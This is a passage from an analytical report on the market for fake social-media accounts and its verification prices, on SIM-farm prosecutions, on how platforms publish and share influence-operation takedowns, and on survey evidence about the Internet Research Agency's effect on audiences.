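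These tests mostly measure defences against spam. Bay and Fredheim estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial customers, although they also found it on 721 political pages. The accounts in the tests resemble the forty that the dam consultant bought to like her posts. The tests provide little evidence of how long her fake nurse account would last.

### The price of a text message

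Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors with thousands of numbers receive these codes for paying customers. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) to track what the vendors charge. They published their first analysis, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), in *Science*.

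COTSI's *Methodology* describes how the team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and chose a handful from the top ten, preferring those that openly list both prices and stock. Every day a script records each vendor's price and stock of verifications for each combination of platform and country. The index averages these prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock, so a low-priced offer with only three verifications left hardly affects the average.

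The price of verifying an account varies widely by country. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verification in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but $0.26 with an American, $0.10 with a British and $0.08 with a Russian number. Prices also varied by platform. Meta was one of the cheapest at $0.08, X and Instagram averaged $0.10, and TikTok $0.11, while Telegram cost $0.89 and WhatsApp $1.02.

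A working account can cost more than the advertised price because some verification attempts fail. When the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the first vendor charged for failures, a success would cost nearly five times the advertised price. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, since platforms have learned to block many of the cheap virtual ones, and physical SIM cards cost more. Yet the NATO centre found finished Instagram accounts for less than a tenth of Cambridge's average price for verifying one. Neither source explains the gap, but sellers may use the cheapest numbers or register by email.

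Cambridge researchers also compared fake account prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but showed no link to elections on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers attribute the difference to the visible phone numbers on Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, which mean that an operator needs numbers from the country that is voting, while a Facebook account can be registered anywhere.

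That is plausible, but prices also rise when supply falls, for example if a platform blocks more numbers before a vote. Fraudsters and ordinary campaign firms also buy verifications. The increase is about 15 cents on a WhatsApp account, which is too little to deter anyone, so it is more useful as a warning that somebody may be stocking up on accounts.

### From SIM card to aged account

The trade begins with people who buy SIM cards. InternetUA's *У Києві засудили творця масштабної ботоферми* (2026) describes a Kyiv man who bought a SIM bank, a device that holds many cards, in March 2020. He stocked it with Ukrainian cards and rented the numbers to a Russian online service until April 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale invasion. The court found that customers had used the resulting accounts for fraud and false bomb threats, and gave him a three-year suspended sentence. His software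 had the same name as one of the four vendors in Cambridge's data.

A larger operation looks like an ordinary technology company. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia, supported by Europol and Eurojust, shut down a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) lists 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 SIM cards and seven arrests, and says the network set up nearly 50 million fake accounts. The State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel”* adds that the business presented itself as legitimate and its numbers worked on more than 160 online services.

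Those figures imply about 1,250 accounts for every card the police seized. The true ratio was probably lower, because the owners would have replaced cards over time. One card can be used on hundreds of platforms, so a verification can cost less than the card. The published cases against the Latvian service concern fraud, and neither agency mentions an influence operation, though a service that doesn't ask customers their purpose could easily have supplied one. Just over a year later, 15min's *Rygoje išaiškinta „botų“ ferma* reported another "bot farm" in Riga, with 4,450 SIM cards.

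Account farms turn the numbers into profiles and store them. The roughly 575,000 Facebook accounts that Meta found in Pakistan were probably such a stockpile. Most had done almost nothing, so a coordination network would have had hardly any behaviour to compare. Meta found them partly through traces left at registration and partly through their names. Someone who didn't know how Hindi works had generated Hindi names by computer, and some were unpronounceable strings of consonants.

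Meta thinks a script created the accounts in bursts and one group built the stock for others to use, though it can't rule out that a single operator both built and used it. At the price the NATO centre found for a Facebook account, 8.6 cents, the whole stock would have been worth about €49,000.

Simple bot accounts cost a few cents in 2019, and their sellers expected to lose them quickly. Accounts with long histories and some human attention could cost several hundred euros and often survived for years. Age makes an account more valuable because platforms may trust an older account more, and so may readers who check when it was created.

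Retail shops are the last link in the supply chain. Bay and Fredheim found Twitter accounts that worked for five or more sellers, and European shops that apparently resold the services of the same Russian suppliers. Okta, a security company, observed dozens of Vietnamese web shops built from the same templates. There are therefore fewer independent suppliers than shops, and closing one wholesaler could disrupt many shops. Political operators and influencers may also be renting the same accounts.

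Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could fully trace only four of ten cryptocurrency payments for the 2025 purchases. One address belonging to a seller apparently based in Russia had received about $265,000 in 26 months. The seller probably has other addresses, but on this evidence it is a small business.

### When only the accounts cost money

AI has made the content nearly free. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 buys thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of videos. They also built a system that, once set up, wrote, illustrated and published posts on all seven platforms with no manual work. If content and labour cost almost nothing, accounts are the remaining expense, and a platform that makes them expensive might still limit an AI-operated campaign.

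At present prices it would hold back very little. To have one account left after five weeks, an operator has to buy enough to cover the losses:

cost per surviving account = price of an account ÷ share that survive

A surviving Facebook account would cost 8.6 ÷ 0.61, or about 14 cents, so the dam consultant would pay less than €6 for forty. On X each would cost about 7 cents, despite the high removal rate, because replacements are so cheap. On VKontakte each would cost 71.5 ÷ 0.04, or nearly €18, and forty would cost €715. These figures assume that accounts for sale last as long as the ones in the NATO centre's test, and accounts that behave more quietly may last longer. But they show that the effects of removal and price multiply, so a platform that does well on only one of them is still cheap to manipulate.

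Keeping fake accounts apart costs far more than buying them. The security company HUMAN bought and dismantled a ready-made phone farm, a rack of cheap smartphone boards that runs many accounts at once. *Скам как стартап по подписке* (Antipov, 2026) reports HUMAN's estimates that a farm costs about $5,000 to start and $450 a month to run, while renting everything, including phones, accounts and AI, costs about $2,970 a month. In the farm HUMAN examined, AI helped write and check the automation but did not run the farm. An operator who doesn't pay to keep the accounts apart leaves technical indicators that investigators can find.

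An influence operator who advertises also needs a payment method. Meta says AI has not automated online fraud from end to end, partly because moving money through real financial institutions is still difficult. That obstacle matters less to influence operators because they don't have to collect money from victims.

AI's effect on the price of an account's reputation is harder to assess. Part of the price of an aged account was the labour of making it look alive. An AI agent can post about football and the weather for a year at little cost, but the account still needs a year to age. Suppose a platform finds 10% of ageing accounts each month. After a year 28% are left, so an account farmer has to start with about 3.5 accounts for every one he sells. If the platform finds 30% a month, only 1.4% are left and he has to start with about 72. Cheap labour would therefore make it more important to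 find ageing accounts early, when there is least behaviour to detect.

### Who pays for stricter checks

Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements, and argue that other countries could regulate SIM cards to discourage manipulation. The comparison can't separate the two causes or rule out others. Britain offers a better test because in April 2025 it became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. If the law works, the price of a British number should rise well above $0.10.

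A country's own rules protect it only in part. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, but they still sold numbers from other countries. A foreign number would look odd to a Russian user on WhatsApp, but Facebook users wouldn't see it, so voters in a country with strict rules remain exposed to accounts registered with numbers from countries with lax rules. The Cambridge team also suggests showing each account's country of origin, as X now does, but admits that many vendors sell ways around such labels.

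Higher prices would hurt mass production most. At the Japanese price, verifying the Pakistani stockpile would cost about $2.8 million, compared with $39 for the eight Facebook accounts behind the network run from France and Spain. Stricter checks would also make it more attractive to hijack accounts or hire real people, as several operations already do.

Honest users would be burdened too. *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), an investigation by *The i Paper*, found that thousands of Britons rent temporary numbers from Russian and Chinese firms to shop or date online without giving out their own. They risk having their data harvested, but their reason for hiding a number is legitimate, and a ban on these rentals would affect them as much as it would affect bot sellers. ID rules are harder to meet for people who share a phone, have no papers or can barely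 afford a SIM card. A $5 charge for opening an account would be more than a day's income for somebody living on $3 a day, while an operator of fake accounts could treat it as a business expense.

The strongest result in the NATO centre's table comes from VKontakte, in Russia, where the government has an obvious interest in knowing who posts what. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say the improvement is consistent with tighter digital control in general, though their test can't establish the cause. Tying every account to a verified person would make fake accounts scarce, but it would also help the authorities find a Russian who criticises the war or a nurse who reports bad conditions at her hospital.

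Platforms can limit the burden by checking advertisers more strictly than other users, since few ordinary users buy ads. Accounts ready to run ads already cost more than regular ones, and the gap is largest on YouTube. The researchers still bought such accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and their ad campaigns received 206,234 views for €130.

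## What publishing takedowns achieved

An operator can replace a removed account for a few cents, but publicity may be harder to recover from. If Meta named the dam consultant's firm in a report, voters would learn that the nurse did not exist, and the consultant's next client might hire somebody else. Reddit could also check whether the consultant had accounts there.

Platforms share what they know through written reports, archives of removed posts, machine-readable lists of indicators, and private messages to other companies and governments.

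### Reports that name operators

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, gives two reasons for reporting: to inform others who work on the problem and to hold operators accountable by exposing them. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has argued that Meta should keep reporting. He considers its attributions some of the strongest in the field, according to CSET's *Old Meets New in Online Influence*.

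The clearest consequence of these reports came in July 2023, when the Council of the EU sanctioned seven Russians and five organisations over Doppelganger, including the Social Design Agency (SDA). EU DisinfoLab (2024) credits reports by Meta and Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, with prompting the sanctions, which no platform could have imposed itself. But SDA kept advertising on Facebook after the sanctions. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that these later ads drew more than 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000.

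Reports also let researchers compare an operator's successive campaigns. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* compares two networks that targeted Libya, both linked to the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Facebook announced the removal of one in October 2019 and the other in December 2020. Both used Pages that posed as independent media, and both posted political cartoons. But one of the later network's outlets also had people on the ground, branded merchandise and a daily podcast.

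### Archives of removed posts

An archive lets other people check a platform's description of an operation. Twitter opened the first one in October 2018. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that it contained 10 million tweets from 3,841 accounts affiliated with the Internet Research Agency (IRA) and 770 possibly based in Iran. DFRLab researchers quickly found that the IRA had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially while Russia was fighting in Ukraine in late 2014 and early 2015. Much of its early work was aimed at a Russian audience, although Americans knew it for interfering in their election.

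By early 2022 Twitter had published 37 datasets from 17 countries, containing more than 200 million posts, according to X. Luceri and colleagues count more than 140 archives, probably because they divide the releases more finely. For accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, Twitter replaced the names with codes, partly to protect anyone it had included by mistake.

Investigators used the archives to question Twitter's conclusions. In December 2021 Twitter described one network as a political spam operation supporting Venezuela's government. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied internet abuse, thought the accounts might belong to four or five separate groups. It found little connecting them beyond popular hashtags, mentions of the same public figures and similar rule-breaking.

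But an archive can't settle such a disagreement. In 2022 Meta gave the observatory part of a network that posted about Palestinian, Angolan and Nigerian politics. The posts alone could have come from three separate operations, but Meta had linked the whole network to one Israeli public relations firm, Mind Force. Twitter may have had similar evidence about the Venezuelan accounts, or it may have grouped unrelated accounts together.

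The archives also helped researchers study operations that Western governments had little reason to publicise. Dang (2023) reports in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* that Stanford researchers used Twitter's data for a paper on US-linked attempts to spread pro-Western narratives abroad.

The most lasting use of published takedown data has probably been to test detection algorithms. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) combined posts from 26 campaigns with posts from comparison accounts so that others could run such tests.

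Meta was less open. Meta (2021) reported that it started a pilot archive in late 2020 with the team behind CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, and that a year later it had shared about 100 takedowns with a small group of researchers. It now runs an Influence Operations Research Archive of posts that were once public, but only researchers Meta has vetted can access it.

### Indicators and private warnings

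*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) included a list of threat indicators so that other defenders could look for the same operators elsewhere. Meta had put such lists in PDF files for years. It now also posts them on the code-sharing site GitHub, arranged by the phases of its kill chain. The index in *Threat Research Indicators* lists 22 releases between the second half of 2025 and the second half of 2026. Its largest collection covers Doppelganger, with more than 6,000 web domains published by late 2024.

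Another platform can block a domain on such a list within minutes, but deciding what to do about users who shared links to it is harder. Meta warns that sharing an operation's links is not enough on its own to tie an account to the campaign, since some people who share a fake *Spiegel* article believe it.

Private sharing leaves the least public evidence. Meta and OpenAI have each removed accounts based on leads from the other, but nobody publishes how many leads are sent, received and acted on. Meta gives better figures for fraud. In its August report, the company says it removed more than 1.4 million assets in one joint operation with the US Justice Department, Thai police and other companies, and shared intelligence that contributed to 63 arrests.

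Meta reports no comparable number for influence operations. The law probably explains part of the difference. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, whereas the EU's diplomatic service defines foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour. Russian police are also unlikely to arrest a contractor working for the Russian government.

### Whether other platforms acted on the lists

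Two groups checked what happened to accounts on other companies' services after Meta named them. The first was the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. One week after Meta's August 2023 report on Spamouflage and several smaller operations, the Alliance looked up the accounts and domains that Meta had listed across 16 platforms.

| Platform | Accounts Meta named | Share gone after a week |
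|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 62 | 95% |
| TikTok | About 8 | 62% |
| Medium | 50 | 40% |
| X | 48 | 10% |
| Eleven others, including YouTube, Pinterest and LinkedIn | At most 20 each | 0% |

The Alliance doesn't give TikTok's total, but three surviving accounts and a removal rate of 62% imply that there were eight. TikTok's rate was lower until *The Guardian* asked the company about the accounts. The check also can't show why an account had disappeared. Reddit may have deleted some of its 62 accounts before Meta published anything, and the slower companies may have acted in the second week.

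The second check followed accounts for longer. On 30 November 2023 Meta named 90 accounts on X, 85 from China, three from Iran and two from Russia. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that X had removed four of them by 16 February 2024, eleven weeks later. That day *The Washington Post* published an article about the accounts, and within about 12 days X suspended 81 more. Five were still active in late April.

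Press coverage apparently got X to act when the list had not. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that X may have been unable to confirm Meta's findings, but it evidently did so in the two weeks after the article. X may also have lacked the staff to check them, since about two-thirds of its employees had left or lost their jobs between Elon Musk's purchase of the company and January 2023.

Outside researchers used the list to look for more accounts. Nine of the 85 Chinese accounts claimed to be in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of just over 4,000 people. The Stanford team found 21 more accounts that seemed to belong to the network, one of which also claimed to be in Nashville. X suspended 11 of the 21 around the same time as the accounts Meta had named. The team also checked Doppelganger domains that Meta had published and found seven active X accounts connected to them.

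Most of this affected few readers. The 85 Chinese accounts had 5,739 followers between them. The Russian network's real audience was on platforms other than X. Its Military Wave brand had 54 followers on X but 31,230 subscribers on Telegram. Another brand, People's Press, had lost its X account but had 13,200 followers on TikTok, apparently on an account that replaced an earlier one.

### The case against disclosure

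Publishing takedowns can teach operators what gave them away. Meta traces one Iranian campaign back to 2013 and attributes it to the International Union of Virtual Media, which the United States has sanctioned. Researchers and platforms had exposed parts of it repeatedly. In early 2024 the operators moved many of the campaign's websites to new internet addresses at the same time, apparently because investigators knew the old ones. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) says that the simultaneous move showed which sites belonged together. The operators have since spread their sites across more hosting companies, so they probably won't make that mistake again.

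Meta tries to limit the damage by publishing the accounts and domains it found while usually keeping its exact methods secret. Operators would learn something even if Meta published nothing, because they can see which of their accounts have disappeared. Keeping the methods secret also prevents outsiders from judging whether they work.

Publicity can also make a weak operation look strong, which some operators want. Facebook uses the term *perception hacking* for persuading people that a vast manipulation campaign exists when it doesn't, so that they stop trusting elections or one another. In Facebook's main example, quoted by the USC Election Cybersecurity Initiative (2021), the IRA claimed in the last hours of the 2018 US midterms to be running thousands of fake accounts. Two years later, Iranian operators used public voter registration data to email Americans and claim that they had hacked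 the election. Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020) reports that they also tried to spread the claim on Facebook. SDA benefited from foreign press coverage by using it to promote its own work.

The platforms respond by publishing their takedowns and saying how small the operation was. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook announced that it had removed 13 fake accounts and two Pages linked to the IRA. Gleicher told reporters that the effort wasn't really working and that he didn't want people to think it was "a large, successful campaign". The Week quoted him under the headline *Facebook identifies Russian operation that apparently sought to 'divide Democratic voters'*, which includes the Russians' aim but not that they were failing.

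Still, secrecy would make bluffing easier. Facebook could contradict the IRA's boast because it had investigated the accounts, and reporters had some reason to believe Facebook because it had been publishing cases for over a year. The best argument for routine reports may be that most of them describe ordinary operations. If a company announced only its most alarming finds, the public would have no way to tell a large operation from an ordinary one.

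Exposing an operation also burdens the investigators. EU DisinfoLab points out that each investigation takes staff time and legal fees from small organisations and can put researchers in danger, while Doppelganger's operators have plenty of money. In May 2024, it judged that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill the operation".

### Whether exposure deters anyone

Colley's *Counter-FIMI* (2026) reviewed English-language research since 2016 for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. Colley concluded that disruption, which includes removals, sanctions and prosecutions, can reduce the short-term spread of an operation's material and raise the operation's costs. It is uncertain whether disruption deters future operations, and he found hardly any research on how it affects operators' decisions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) similarly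 rated removing inauthentic networks as modestly effective, based on limited knowledge, and rated deterrence and related statecraft lower.

SDA is the best-documented case, and exposure did not deter it. In 2026 VSquare reported on a further leak showing that the company kept working throughout 2025, after the sanctions, the domain seizures and the first leak, and had plans for 2026. James Pamment, who had also studied the earlier leak, saw "a pattern of reckless escalation" in the new documents. But SDA's client was the Russian presidential administration, which was never likely to stop out of embarrassment. A marketing firm that also runs ordinary advertising campaigns has more to lose from being named in a report.

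The same may be true of freelancers. In late 2025 Meta described social media managers in several African countries who ran Pages and ads, probably for Russians. Meta believed most of them didn't know who was ultimately paying, and said it was publishing the cases partly so that others would ask more questions about their clients. That seems a more realistic aim than persuading the sponsors to stop. But some of these managers came back with fake accounts after Meta removed them, and the sponsors quickly replaced others.

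### How the system shrank

Twitter stopped adding to its public archive in early 2022, before Musk bought the company, and began sending new datasets to a consortium of approved researchers, with account names intact. By the time of the takeover on 27 October, Twitter had accepted about 50 researchers and was preparing at least a dozen datasets. Dang reported the following January that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the consortium had left and that members had received nothing new for at least two months. X still has a web page that invites applications and offers the old archive for download.

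In 2023 the company also ended the cheap data access that much academic work depended on, as The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) described. It then sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research critical of the company. Dang found that some researchers feared legal trouble, and one had moved a study to another platform.

Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, provides more detail about each post, but ICPSR, the University of Michigan's data archive, must review applicants. Only academic and nonprofit researchers can get access, so a commercial newspaper that used CrowdTangle to follow a suspicious Page can't simply switch to the library.

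Stanford wound down most of its observatory's work on elections and influence operations in 2024, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation accused its researchers of helping to censor Americans. The university denied that it was dismantling the group. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Samantha Bradshaw, who studies online manipulation, told Canadian MPs that partnerships between platforms and universities had been a real success. But she said neither side had done enough to protect the researchers from the backlash.

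The US government withdrew from this work in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that had warned platforms about foreign operations. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to wind down the centre that coordinated intelligence on the subject. Platforms can still get help from other governments. Meta says a report by the French agency Viginum helped it investigate a group of African freelancers whose Pages had about 621,400 followers.

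Meta published no threat report between May and December 2025. It then moved to two a year, which Meta said in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) would better fit the timing of the reports that European law requires. The change matters most for indicators, which lose value as operators replace their accounts and domains. If Meta removes a network in January, other defenders may not see the indicators until August, unless Meta sends them privately.

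### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some transparency from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services pose to society, including coordinated manipulation. They must also give data to vetted researchers, and fines can reach 6% of global revenue. The United States has no equivalent, as The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* points out. In October 2025 members of Congress had to write to platforms to ask how many bots they had.

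The DSA does not oblige a platform to publish each takedown or to act on another company's list. A related EU code of conduct calls for regular figures, but these contain little information about particular operations. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) records one CIB network aimed at the European Economic Area in the second half of 2025, alongside nearly 1.8 billion fake Facebook accounts worldwide.

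The rules on access to internal data took effect in late October 2025. A research team applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which for Meta is Ireland. If the regulator approves the team and its project, the platform has to provide the data. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025) recommends virtual clean rooms, secure online workspaces that control what researchers can bring in or take out. The catalogue offers data on shared links, teenagers' well-being and the 2020 US election, but does not mention removed influence networks or how many applicants have received data.

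Enforcement has been slow. A DSA procedure against X was already open in November 2024, according to CeMAS, but the European Commission did not fine the company until December 2025. The €120 million fine was partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Earlier that autumn, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also making access too difficult.

The law could still produce better evidence than Twitter's archive did, because vetted researchers can request data that was never public, such as how many people saw a network's posts. But it covers only risks within the EU, so a study of how long Facebook left the Honduran president's troll farm running would probably not qualify. Each team must also apply separately, whereas anyone could download the posts in Twitter's archive to check the company's account of an operation.

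## What is known about effects on audiences

The number of people who saw a network's posts does not show how many it influenced, though the two are easy to confuse. *Output* is what the operators publish, and *exposure* is how many people saw it or could have seen it. *Engagement* is what people visibly did in response, such as liking or sharing a post. An *effect* is a change in what someone believes or does. In their study of 49 deceptive networks around the 2020 US election, Appel and colleagues had figures from Meta for output, exposure and engagement, but not for effects.

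| Measure | The 49 networks on Facebook, June 2020 to February 2021 |
|---|---|
| Output | 81,729 posts from 4,101 accounts |
| Exposure | 175 million views by 36.8 million American adults, not counting ads |
| Engagement | 5.7% of those people, or about 2.1 million, reshared something |
| Effect | Not established |

Platforms log the first three automatically, but the follower counts in takedown reports are a poor measure of exposure. Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA, ran the network with the widest reach. Its accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users directly, and 13 million through people outside the network who reshared its posts.

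Exposure can mean very little, since Meta counted a view when a post was on screen for more than a quarter of a second. To measure an effect, researchers have to ask people what they think at least twice and find out what they saw in between. Two teams did this to study the Twitter accounts of the Internet Research Agency (IRA).

### Two surveys of people who met the trolls

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, reused a survey they had designed for another purpose. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week the same questions in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the team a restricted list of 4,256 IRA accounts, which they used to find respondents who had interacted with one. They counted as interaction liking or retweeting a troll's tweet,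 following a troll, and weaker contact, such as having a friend who mentioned a troll.

About 19% of the respondents had interacted with an IRA account at some point. The main comparison used only the 44 who did so for the first time between the two surveys, and set them against 1,106 people who had not. The team looked at six outcomes:

- how warmly respondents felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
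- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

Interacting with the trolls had no significant association with any of them.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the 2016 election. YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in three waves between April 2016 and the last days of the campaign, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The team collected the 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before the election by the accounts respondents followed, and searched them for IRA material. This shows what could have appeared in a person's timeline, but not what the person read.

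About 15 people, 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposure to IRA posts, and 10% of respondents accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many IRA posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had no IRA posts. Most IRA posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts.

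Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. Bail and colleagues had found a similar audience, in which the people most likely to interact with trolls were very interested in politics and followed mostly political accounts from their own side. Trolls who urged committed Trump supporters to vote for Trump could do little to change their votes.

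The IRA was nevertheless good at attracting attention. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) traced how tweets spread during the campaign and estimated that the average troll had about 70 times the influence of the average ordinary user. Ordinary users were still the main source of what spread because there were far more of them. But the estimate defines influence as getting retweeted, and people mostly retweet what they already like.

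### How large an effect the surveys could have missed

Neither survey shows that the effect was zero. With 44 people in one group and 1,106 in the other, the uncertainty in the difference between them, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, is roughly:

standard error ≈ √(1/44 + 1/1,106) ≈ 0.15

By a rough calculation, the study by Bail and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. The team's statistical model may have been somewhat more sensitive than this suggests. Eady and colleagues cite large field experiments in which targeted issue ads changed Americans' positions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. If the trolls had been thirty times as persuasive as those ads, Bail and colleagues would have had only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

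They also ran a longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people had interacted with trolls. By the same calculation, it could have detected an effect of about 0.21 standard deviations, but it found no effect. However, it measured only where people placed themselves on a five-point ideological scale, and a troll could make someone angrier at the other party without changing that placement.

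Eady and colleagues tested which effects their data could rule out, and for 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation they could exclude a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be six points. This is good evidence against a dramatic change of opinion, but an effect the size of an ordinary political ad's would be far too small for the study to detect.

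The best estimate was that exposure to the IRA's tweets reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, about the same as the top of that range, but the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. If 0.78% of Wisconsin's Twitter users had switched from Clinton to Trump and no other votes had changed, the margin would have moved by about a third of a point. Clinton would also have needed other states to win the election. The IRA's tweets alone are therefore unlikely to have decided it.

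Both surveys are observational, so the people who met the trolls may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Evidence for the opposite conclusion has the same problem. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) examined users whom the IRA's accounts had contacted. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports the 2020 study's finding that these users changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets, and describes that finding as correlational. The trolls may have approached people who were already becoming more involved in politics.

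Both surveys were also limited to Twitter, and Eady and colleagues could not examine images or videos. Bail and colleagues began after Twitter had cut the number of IRA accounts active each day from about 300 to 100. Neither team could tell whether journalists had picked up trolls' stories or whether rallies the IRA promoted had changed anyone's mind. A null result for IRA tweets is also not evidence about the effects of the leak of the Clinton campaign's emails, which was a separate operation.

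The results also do not cover personalities whom people choose to follow for months. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which TikTok influencers had substantial effects on attitudes towards American politics. An operator who builds a well-liked persona, or hires a real influencer, may sway people much more than a stranger whose tweet appears once in their timeline.

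### News coverage, harassment and distrust

A fake account can influence people who never see it if a journalist quotes it, as the *Los Angeles Times* did with the IRA. Reporters also use follower counts and trending topics to judge what the public cares about, and fake accounts can distort both. *Fake It 'Til You Make It* (2020) compared how many followers members of all national parliaments in the EU lost when Twitter purged millions of bots in July 2018, and found the drops concentrated among radical right politicians. It didn't examine whether the inflated counts had affected what anyone thought of those politicians.

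*Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh, 2024), a preliminary draft, examines a change Twitter made in November 2022 to the system through which software connects to the site, which made bots harder to run. Singh had estimated how many of the accounts engaging with each of 382 members of Congress were bots. Members with many bots among those accounts lost followers on Twitter after the change, but not on Facebook or Instagram. Over the next 15 months, they also received less coverage in online articles and on television news.

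This is the best direct evidence here that fake popularity affects the news, but it isn't very strong. The estimates depend on Botometer, which has labelled many real people as bots. November 2022 was also the month of the midterm elections and came just after Elon Musk took over Twitter. Either event could have changed which politicians journalists wrote about.

Harassment can do damage without persuading anybody. If forty fake accounts call a nurse a liar whenever she posts about a local dam, she may stop posting, and her neighbours won't see what she would have written. A survey of the neighbours' opinions would find no change. The harassment that Sophie Zhang reported in Azerbaijan may have silenced people in this way.

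The evidence on silencing comes from research on hate speech. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) cites studies in which hate speech caused fear and trauma among its targets and made them less likely to take part in public debate. These findings probably apply to abuse from fake accounts too, since people who receive threats usually can't tell whether the sender is real. But they don't show how many people covert networks have silenced. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the targets of a known network and check whether they published less than similar people who weren't targeted.

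The argument about distrust is even less tested. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. The belief that Russia had decided the 2016 election cast doubt on Trump's presidency and may have made people more likely to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This is plausible, but their survey did not test it.

Appel and colleagues asked Facebook users whether they believed the 2020 election was legitimate. They could link the answers to exposure to only two networks, both profit-seeking, from Kosovo and North Macedonia, because too few of their roughly 73,000 participants had seen the others during the relevant weeks. People who saw these two networks' posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones and clicked on more partisan news. Most of these differences disappeared once the team adjusted for participants'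 prior characteristics. Appel and colleagues warn that the results don't establish whether the networks had an effect.

Seeing a fake account is different from knowing that fakes exist. An experiment could test the effect of knowing by showing some people a news story about a takedown and then asking everyone how much they trust elections and unfamiliar accounts. If the story reduced trust, platforms would have to weigh the benefits of publicising takedowns against the harm, including harm to honest people such as a real nurse whose neighbours dismiss her as a bot.

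### What removal does to audiences

Very few studies have examined whether takedowns affect the people a network had reached, and none of those discussed here measured people's beliefs before and after a covert influence network was removed. A 2021 review for the Carnegie Endowment found a "dearth of rigorous, independent empirical research" on countermeasures and noted that platforms rarely share the results of their internal studies. Five years later, Di Marco and colleagues wrote that even the extent to which coordinated accounts influence the spread of information was still "largely unexplored".

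The closest substitute is Thomas and Wahedi's work on hate organisations, whose members mostly did not hide who they were working with. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked at Meta, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of such an organisation at once, and followed 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with those members' posts. The removals happened on different dates, depending on how quickly investigators could gather evidence, so the researchers could compare an audience that had just lost its organisation with audiences that had not yet lost theirs.

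Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. Afterwards they saw nearly 0.5 fewer a day, and the number fell even when the team excluded posts by the removed members. The people who had viewed the organisation's posts most reacted by viewing and producing more hateful content, but this backlash reversed within two months.

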